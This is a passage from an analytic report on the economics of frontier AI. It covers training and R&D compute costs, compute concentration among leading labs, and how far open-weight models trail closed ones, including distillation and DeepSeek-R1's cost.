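Barnett's totals also leave out failed experiments and later work to confirm that a method still helps in a large model. That confirmation matters a great deal for a small developer. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Conversely, Gundlach and colleagues point out that a scale-dependent method may seem unremarkable in a small test, and that some methods might make small models worse. A team with eight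 chips could therefore invent such a method and discard it.

Discovery is also becoming more expensive. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, Barnett found that the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent interval 1.9 to 3.4). Hardware capacity grew 2.1-fold, while the computing power a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. That is 10 to 100 times less compute than developers used to train frontier models in 2025, but too much for most university groups. Barnett studied only open models, so closed laboratories may already be running larger experiments.

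### Who benefits when everyone can copy

Once a method is public, its effect on competition depends on what each developer can do with it. Pilz and colleagues, who distinguished the access effect from the performance effect, treat performance as depending on how much a developer spends on training compute. Cheaper chips and better algorithms both raise the performance a developer gets for a given sum.

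Suppose a model that can do a valuable job costs $1 billion to train. One developer spends that much on each model, another spends $100 million and a third spends $1 million. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the second developer can afford to train such a model, and after a thousandfold gain the third can too. This is the access effect. But the tenfold gain also lets the richest developer train a model that would previously have cost $10 billion, which is the performance effect. As long as all three benefit equally and keep their budgets constant, the richest developer reaches every new ability first.

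The access effect can be fast. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But Pilz and colleagues note that the leaders have raised their spending faster than everyone else, and that their many skilled researchers may produce advances that the leaders keep to themselves.

Greater efficiency may even encourage the extra spending. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* notes that more efficient use of water has often increased total consumption, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly just cut costs. The outcome for AI depends on how easily firms can substitute it for other things they buy. If they can do so easily, cheaper training will lead them to spend more of their budgets on AI.

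Scale-dependent methods strengthen the performance effect, but by less than the growing multiples in the table might suggest. On Gundlach's curves, a developer with 10²² FLOP and another with 10²⁰ would have LSTM losses of 1.33 and 1.81 above the floor, a gap of 0.48. If both switched to the early Transformer, their losses would fall to 0.83 and 1.24, a gap of 0.42. If the switch had instead given both the same 280-fold gain, the gap would have narrowed to 0.33. Diminishing returns narrow the gap, and scale dependence cancels more than half of that narrowing.

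Those diminishing returns underlie the "meek models" argument, which the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) repeats in a brief. But a small remaining difference in loss can matter a lot or not at all, depending on the use. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s. After that, more compute did little for the leaders, and smaller developers could catch up. In share trading or a lawsuit, where the value comes from beating an opponent, even a slight lead can be decisive.

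Smaller developers can also avoid direct competition by specializing. When Pilz and colleagues wrote, several companies had built models that were much weaker than GPT-4 in general but better at finance, coding assistance or role-play. Uses may become more varied once individuals and research groups can train capable models, because they have a wider range of interests than companies.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI and computing, argues that being first would not protect a small company that finds a way to beat the leading models with little compute. A method that beats established ones at low compute should do even better at high compute, so the leading companies would have every reason to adopt it, and they already have the data centres. The inventor would need one to two years to turn even a national government's budget into working compute, and by then the leaders would have applied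 the method on a larger scale. Nesov puts the cost of a one-gigawatt site, of the kind due for completion in 2026, at about $45 billion.

His example is reasoning models. OpenAI introduced them, other developers quickly adopted the technique, and he thinks the companies with the most compute benefited most. The example shows that new methods spread between well-funded firms, but because OpenAI was already a leader, it doesn't show how a small developer would fare after inventing one.

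The argument also depends on the method leaking before its inventor can expand. A company that kept the key details secret could use the time to rent chips or partner with a firm that owns them. The partner would probably take a large share of the gains, so compute would remain valuable, but a different group could still take the lead. More fundamentally, Nesov assumes that every important method keeps improving with compute, and some may not.

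### Improvements that suit small budgets

Better selection of training text is the improvement most likely to help small developers more than large ones. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a publicly known recipe for building a model and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models using different combinations of recipe and text. They used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest compute budget, newer text had the same effect as 12 times the compute, and newer recipes had the same effect as 3.7 times. The best text of 2025 came from much larger collections of web pages, which its compilers filtered with a program trained to predict what would help a model.

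Anyone can download these collections, so a university or a small company can get the twelvefold gain. Patel and Han suspect that the gain would be smaller in a large model. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas a large one can absorb mediocre pages along with good ones and needs far more text. Strict filtering would leave so little text that the developer would have to train on it dozens of times. Forethought cites a paper claiming that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all.

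Newer recipes show the opposite pattern. Patel and Han argue that these recipes are valuable mainly because they prevent breakdowns when developers add parameters and chips, and small developers rarely have these problems. In their experiments, recipes and text together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, about half the usual estimate. This agrees with Gundlach's finding of slow progress at small scale, although easy tests and a different choice of recipes could also have lowered the figure.

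But public text is only part of the supply. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that AI companies also spend billions of dollars a year on private material written by human experts.

The strongest practical case for small developers is the NanoGPT speed-run, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time. An entrant needs very little compute by industry standards, and many contributors have brought the time down by building on one another's work. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson described a process much like this, in which many small insights accumulate across a community.

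A training run can get faster for several reasons, and not all of them apply to large models. In 2024, a 9 percent improvement came from installing a newer version of PyTorch, a standard software library for training models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* classes this as an optimisation for a particular machine and model size. Such gains can be large when the original setup is inefficient, but they are limited because no software can make a chip exceed its maximum speed. They may not help a large developer, which has different hardware and its own engineers working on the same problem.

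Improvements to the model itself have a better chance of carrying over. The four later changes to the Transformer kept roughly the same advantage at every size Gundlach and colleagues tested, so a small experiment would have estimated their value fairly well. But those tests stopped at 29 million parameters, and the field had already adopted the changes. Speed-run entries haven't been through that selection. The contest also rewards whatever helps a small model within minutes, so contributors have little reason to pursue a method that helps only in a run thousands of times as large.

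## Estimating the cost of competing at the frontier

News reports about the cost of frontier AI usually give the price of a single training run, which is a small part of what a frontier developer spends. A realistic estimate also includes the preceding experiments, the staff, and the compute used to answer customers' queries.

### From one training run to a yearly bill

The *final run* is the one that produces the model a company releases. A forecaster who knows the hardware can estimate the run's cost by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the hourly rent per chip. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With values near the middle (60,000 chips, 120 days, $2), the run would have cost about $350 million. The low ends of all three ranges give $130 million and the high ends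 give $1.2 billion, but the true values are unlikely to all fall at the same end.

For models whose hardware is secret, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert training compute into money:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the chip's maximum in FLOP per second, utilisation is the fraction of that speed the run achieves, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. An H800, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 25 percent utilisation and $2 per chip per hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $22 million. Outsiders estimate that Claude Mythos took 10²⁷ FLOP, which would cost $2.2 billion at the same rates. Anthropic probably paid less, because newer chips do more work per dollar.

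Final training runs made up only a small part of OpenAI's compute bill in 2024. According to press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors, it spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on serving customers. It also booked $1 billion for research compute whose cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so OpenAI would have bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024, bringing its total for research and development (R&D) compute to $5 billion. The final runs of the released models accounted for about $500 million of that. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

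Denain and Wu checked whether final training runs were also a small share of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They compared about a year of each firm's R&D compute spending with the estimated cost of the models it released a quarter later. Final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. A forecaster who knows only the cost of the final runs could therefore estimate R&D compute spending by multiplying that cost by between 4 and 10.

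The multiplier may be smaller for followers, who can see which ideas worked for the leaders and skip many experiments. MiniMax's figure fits this prediction, while Z.ai's does not. But MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model's family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent.

Compute for R&D is only part of what AI developers spend. Epoch AI has broken down total spending at three developers, using company filings for the two Chinese firms and press reports of near-final projections for Anthropic.

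| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute to serve customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff and other costs | 30% | 43% | 38% |

An estimate that counts only compute can leave out more than half the cost of research. OpenAI's R&D expenses were $19 billion in 2025, of which only about $8 billion was for compute and the other roughly $11 billion was for staff, data and everything else. Staff alone accounted for 15 percent of costs at MiniMax and 23 percent at Z.ai.

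Anthropic's filings for its planned stock-market listing give more recent figures. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At most 27 percent of that went to serving customers, and at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, went to training, research and internal use. In the third quarter, the company spent $9.9 billion on compute, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). If the 66 percent share held, Anthropic was spending about $26 billion a year on training, research and internal use. A new rival would need roughly that much a year to match it, in addition to the cost of staff and serving customers.

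Part of the $26 billion reflects high prices. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. A rival with time to plan could get the same compute for less.

Serving costs are less of an obstacle for a newcomer than R&D, because they grow with the number of customers, who usually pay for what they use. R&D spending comes before the first sale and is largely a *sunk cost*, meaning that a firm can't recover it if it leaves the market.

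### Compute in use at five developers

A developer's total compute is another measure of what rivals must match, and it isn't affected by differences in accounting and rent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute that five developers use for research, training and serving. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak speed as a developer's mix of chips. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX has bought. The last column gives each developer's share of the five-firm total.

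| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% |

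These were still the latest estimates in late November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the evidence differs from firm to firm. OpenAI had disclosed that the data centres it uses had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's chips matched the mix Nvidia sold each year, and divided the power by what each type of server draws. The result was roughly 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or 1.74 million in total. To check this, Epoch AI took OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion and divided the implied year-end rate of spending by typical rents, which gave 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

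The main evidence for Anthropic's computing power is a guess by its rival OpenAI, which told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Anthropic's cloud bill was only 42 percent of OpenAI's, but cheaper chips or a burst of growth late in the year could explain the difference. Based on data-centre records, two Amazon sites probably supplied Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, and it rented many more chips elsewhere, so a total above a million is plausible.

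For Google and Meta, the hard part is estimating how the parent company divides its chips between its AI laboratory and everything else. Google owned chips equivalent to about 5 million H100s. Epoch AI assumed that 69 percent were running and that DeepMind used 46 percent of those, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents. The 46 percent is largely guesswork, and the true share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Meta needs many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see, and Epoch AI assumed that Meta's laboratory used about half.

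The SpaceXAI figure is the most reliable because the company has described its two large Colossus data centres near Memphis in detail. Even so, the documentation gives a median of 635,000 instead of 615,000. That difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the Google and Meta figures.

### Owners, users and concentration

Most of these developers don't own the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that five cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major specialist AI developer that owned most of its compute, according to Epoch AI.

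The median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but some of those chips were not yet installed. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five used 38 percent of them. If it takes six months, only 12 million were running and the five used 51 percent. A longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta, so Epoch AI's conclusion that the five probably used less than half is reasonable, though the margin is small.

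Adding the 71 percent to the 38 percent would double-count some chips, such as those that Amazon owns and Anthropic rents. The two figures also reflect different obstacles. A newcomer can rent chips instead of building a data centre, but it will probably rent from one of a few large owners, two of which run competing AI laboratories. Google has so far rented chips to Anthropic despite competing with it.

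The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) summarises concentration in one number by adding up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A single firm scores 10,000. For the five developers at the end of 2025, the calculation is

28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,200

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 4.5. The doubts about Google don't affect the result much. If DeepMind's compute were at the top of its interval and the others stayed at their medians, the index would rise only to about 2,450.

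The choice of firms matters much more. Five equal firms would score 2,000, so most of the 2,200 comes from counting five firms. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only the largest US developers and leaves out all the Chinese ones. Adding five hypothetical developers with 200,000 H100-equivalents each would lower the index to about 1,700, roughly the score of six equal firms.

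Measured against all 16 million running chips, the five developers contribute only about 325 points to the index. The total would be slightly higher if the remaining users are numerous and small, and much higher if a few of them are large. But this version of the index is less relevant to competition between AI assistants, because many of those chips recommend videos or serve other purposes. Ownership is more concentrated, since five owners who together hold 71 percent contribute at least 1,000 points, even if their shares are equal.

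The index also doesn't measure how expensive it is to compete. From the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, the five developers' combined compute grew about fourfold, while the HHI among them stayed near 2,200. By the end of 2025, a newcomer needed about four times as much compute as a year earlier to hold the same share.

### How fast the bill has grown

OpenAI has the longest record. Its data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster, about 17-fold over the two years, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Its cloud bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, has testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic started lower and has grown faster. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts its compute spending at $433 million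 for all of 2023, less than a twentieth of what it spent in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

The $100 million reported for GPT-4 is out of date. A training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, within Epoch AI's estimated range for GPT-4, would cost about $45 million at recent compute rental prices by Denain and Wu's formula, even without newer methods. Meanwhile, the yearly cost of staying at the frontier has risen from hundreds of millions of dollars to tens of billions.

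Announced totals can overstate the current cost as badly as a single training run understates it. Anthropic has signed contracts for about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. But CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that only $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and about half the total before the end of 2030.

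A developer doesn't need to pay for all its hardware up front either. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans for $50 billion of infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how outside investors came to lend nearly all of the $50 billion. A separate company borrows $34.5 billion to buy the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders.

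Most of those lenders wanted more than Anthropic's promise to pay. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic defaults. The main part of that supported debt pays 5.75 percent interest, while the $4.5 billion without support pays 8.5 percent. Some of the difference is because the lenders with Broadcom's support are also repaid first. A newcomer without a large supplier behind it would probably be able to borrow much less, and at a higher rate.

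### Testing the claim that entry is closed

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, is the best evidence that a new firm can reach the frontier despite these costs. It trained an early model on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle, and by September 2024 it was running 100,000 chips of its own at Colossus. It spent $6 billion on Colossus that year and ended it with about as much compute as Anthropic.

xAI found it harder to keep up with the frontier than to reach it. In 2025 it tripled its compute, but Anthropic's grew nearly sixfold, so xAI went from having roughly as much compute as Anthropic to having about half as much. Frontier spending has since risen so much that the $6 billion that paid for most of xAI's entry would have covered less than two months of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026.

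In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. The deal suggests that some of the chips were worth more to Anthropic than to the company that had bought them, but it doesn't show that xAI's entry had failed. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI still had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, well above its total six months earlier, and SpaceX was continuing to expand Colossus 2.

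It also shows that an entrant that quits during a chip shortage can recover part of its investment by renting out the chips it owns. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips from October 2026. If these are Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is about $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent, roughly three times the going rate on long contracts in August 2025. This rental income may not last, since either side can end the Anthropic contract on 90 days' notice once its initial periods expire in early 2027. An entrant that rents chips instead of buying them has to pay these high prices.

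Meta's renewed effort is evidence about rich firms, not new ones. In 2024 it trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, using about twice as much compute as GPT-4. The following year it trained a larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, but never released it. Meta then spent $15 billion on a deal to bring in the head of the data company Scale AI, hired researchers from its competitors, and roughly quadrupled its laboratory's compute within the year. It could do this because its advertising business brings in over $200 billion a year. In May 2026 Epoch AI still described Meta as trying to catch up, so money and chips had not been enough to restore its position quickly.

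Newer laboratories without such a parent work on a smaller scale. Reflection AI, an American start-up, has agreed to rent compute from SpaceX for $150 million a month. At the price Google is paying, that would rent about 46,000 H100-equivalents, less than half the number xAI started with at Colossus in 2024. By comparison, Anthropic has raised $141 billion since it was founded, and it proposes in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell new shares worth another $56 billion to $63 billion.

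Z.ai has achieved far more than its budget would suggest. In the year to June 2025 it spent $216 million on R&D compute, less than a twentieth of what OpenAI had spent in 2024. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber skills and matched the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. Z.ai had probably increased its spending by the time it built GLM-5.3, and the model may be further behind on other tasks.

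## Measuring how far followers trail and how they catch up

Z.ai came within six or seven months of the leaders on cyber skills with a small fraction of their budget. To find out whether that is typical, a forecaster needs to measure the delay consistently. The *lag* is the time from when a frontier model first reaches a given score to when a follower's model first matches it. Most published lags compare open-weight models with closed ones, because most developers of open-weight models are followers with much less compute. This comparison leaves out followers that keep their weights private.

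### Working out a lag from dated models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI publishes the scores with release dates, so readers can calculate how long open-weight models take to catch up. OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores 150.0, on 7 August 2025. The first open-weight model to pass it was Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 and which the Chinese developer Moonshot released on 20 April 2026. The lag at a score of 150.0 is about eight and a half months.

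A forecaster could also start from Kimi K2.6's score of 151.6. The first closed model to reach that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025, only five months before Kimi K2.6. The table gives both calculations for this case and an earlier one.

| Score to reach | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 25 July 2025 | 4.0 months |
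| 145.8 | o3, 16 April 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 25 July 2025 | 3.3 months |
| 150.0 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 8.4 months |
| 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 5.0 months |

Measuring the lag from the leader's score shows a customer how long it took for an open-weight model to match a particular closed model. Measuring it from the follower's score makes followers look closer to the leader, because it gives the shortest lag of all the scores that the model was the first follower to pass.

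The lag also grows every day until a follower releases something better. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, simply because 29 more days had passed.

### Lags in 2026

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI made the comparison less dependent on single releases by repeating it for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, they took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To allow for error in the index, they recalculated it many times from resampled benchmark scores and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead at least 5 percent of the time. The lag averaged four months. The gap in score averaged 8 points (90 percent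 interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025, when a similar analysis found an average lag of three months since January 2023.

The 5 percent rule makes followers' lag look shorter. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148.2, with a margin of error that overlaps widely with that of GPT-5. The rule may therefore count it as level with GPT-5 nearly three months before Kimi K2.6 scored higher than GPT-5. When Edwards and Emberson required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. This stricter test is closer to the definition above, and its result is a safer figure for a forecast.

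Raschka's more recent measurements use the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which keeps one scale over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 points, while the overall leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagships were two to six months behind when their weights came out, including Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days and Kimi K3 at 95. Raschka starts from the follower's score, so his figures are at the low end of what a forecaster could reasonably report.

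The choice of index can change the apparent trend. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) fitted a line in June to the lag on another Artificial Analysis index and projected that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026, the same day as Raschka's measurement. Dborin didn't trust the result, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Much of the improvement on the main index had come from coding.

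### Why customers may wait longer than the benchmarks suggest

Edwards and Emberson warn that their four-month estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers work harder to raise public scores. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a clear example when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model performed about as well as American models released two months earlier. On a set of benchmarks CAISI had fixed in advance, it performed like GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

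The difference came from certain kinds of test. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent on a well-known mathematics competition, and GPT-5.5 scored 100. But on PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a partly private set of abstract puzzles, they scored 46 and 79 percent. A customer who judged DeepSeek V4 Pro by its mathematics score would have expected it to be much better at programming than it was.

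Long tasks can also reveal a larger gap than short ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on 70 short cyber tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models of February on the short tasks, a lag of four months. On a 32-step simulated attack that AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier.

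AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so followers had narrowed the gap. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few such simulations. It also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so its results probably understate their abilities slightly. At least one area besides cyber also has a longer lag than the general average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning from photographs of furniture assembly.

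How far Kimi K3 trails the leading models depends on the task. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it joined them on its release in July 2026, when the evaluator Arena ranked it above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 for front-end coding. But it came tenth on the Vals Index, a test of more practical work, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. The Decoder reports that K3 was also far behind the leading American models on ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in part of the Chrome browser. CAISI says its estimate of K3's overall cyber ability is less certain than its estimates for other models because it is based on that benchmark alone.

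A model may also become useful suddenly, once it is reliable enough to do a whole job. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used DeepSeek-R1, the open-weight reasoning model of January 2025, for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but they contrast R1 with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. RedMonk thinks closed models first became good enough for such work in November 2025, and open-weight models between April and July 2026. This gives a lag in usefulness of five to eight months, although the figure depends on RedMonk's judgement of "good enough".

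Low prices can shorten the lag in use for customers who don't need the best model. AISI calculated that one long run of a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models, Chinese models' share of companies' use rose from 4.5 percent in early 2025 to 63 percent in the first week of July 2026, according to @IT. But OpenRouter is a poor sample of the market, since most Claude users don't go through it.

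### New methods, copied methods and copied answers

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three ways a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up. It can invent better methods, replicate the leaders' methods, or train its models on the output of the leaders' models. Each closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

Of the three ways to catch up, only invention could take a follower past the frontier. Scarce compute gives a developer reason to look for savings, and DeepSeek has found several, including a way to use less memory on long texts and a cheaper way to train reasoning models. A small developer can also take more risks, because a failed experiment on a small run wastes less money. But the leaders can run more experiments, and they gain more from methods that work best at large scale. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay early-career researchers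 about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Google and OpenAI developed the Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models, so invention has probably favoured the leaders so far.

Replication takes fewer resources than invention because the follower already knows that the goal can be reached. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team that knew only its broad design came close to reproducing it within seven months. The team's program, RoseTTAFold, scored 80 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half as much compute. Several developers also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute.

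Even if a follower knows a method perfectly, the leader keeps improving while the follower trains its model. If a training run takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve. Followers also need experiments to make a borrowed method work, and MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final runs. Meanwhile, the leaders read the followers' papers and hire their researchers. Replication therefore keeps followers competitive but narrows the gap less than its low cost suggests.

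*Distillation*, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps followers more than the leader. A follower can learn from a model trained with far more compute than the follower has, while the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Strict distillation uses the stronger model's full set of probabilities for each token, but outsiders can usually get only the finished text.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, takes a modest amount of text. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of some 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total, to pass R1's abilities on to smaller models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and alleges that MiniMax collected at least 10 million exchanges. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, that would be 100 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training substantially. Several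 leading Chinese developers deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but the evidence is patchy. The Olmo 3 models beat the best open models of their size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only one part of the method. Distilled models may also do well on the benchmarks their developers had in mind and worse elsewhere, especially on questions that depend on factual knowledge. To make a model reason well in many settings, a developer normally still has to train it by trial and error, which requires additional compute and practice problems.

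### What was cheap about DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is the most famous case of a follower catching up while using less compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took 4 × 10²⁵. The guess assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the extra training for reasoning took little compute. If the guess is right, DeepSeek used about a tenth as much compute as OpenAI.

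R1's training would have cost about $9 million at the rate calculated earlier for H800 chips, $22 million for 10²⁵ FLOP. Almost all of that was for the base model, DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI's table gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and 3.5 × 10²⁴ for the first version of R1, so turning V3 into a reasoning model added about 6 percent to the training compute.

The $9 million figure for DeepSeek's R1 leaves out experiments, failed runs, staff and data. If final runs made up the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at MiniMax and Z.ai, the research compute behind R1 would have cost roughly $40 million to $70 million. OpenAI had also already paid to discover that reasoning models worked. Epoch AI thinks many claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated.

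R1 also scored slightly lower than o1 on the ECI, 139.9 to 142.8, although the margins of error overlap. It beat o1-preview, the early version OpenAI had released 130 days earlier. The first open-weight model to score higher than the full o1 was Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking, more than seven months after o1's release. Earlier followers had been much slower. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on a test of machine-learning tasks.

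DeepSeek also trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series on R1's outputs. The table shows how much of R1's performance they kept on AIME (a difficult mathematics competition), MATH (easier mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). It counts only the parameters active for each token, and R1 has many more in total.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
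|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model kept 95 percent of R1's score on MATH but only 69 percent on GPQA. The smallest model's GPQA score was not much better than the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers. Distillation can therefore save a follower a lot of compute if it needs a model for one narrow use, but a broadly capable assistant still requires a fairly large model.

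### Making up for a tenth of the compute

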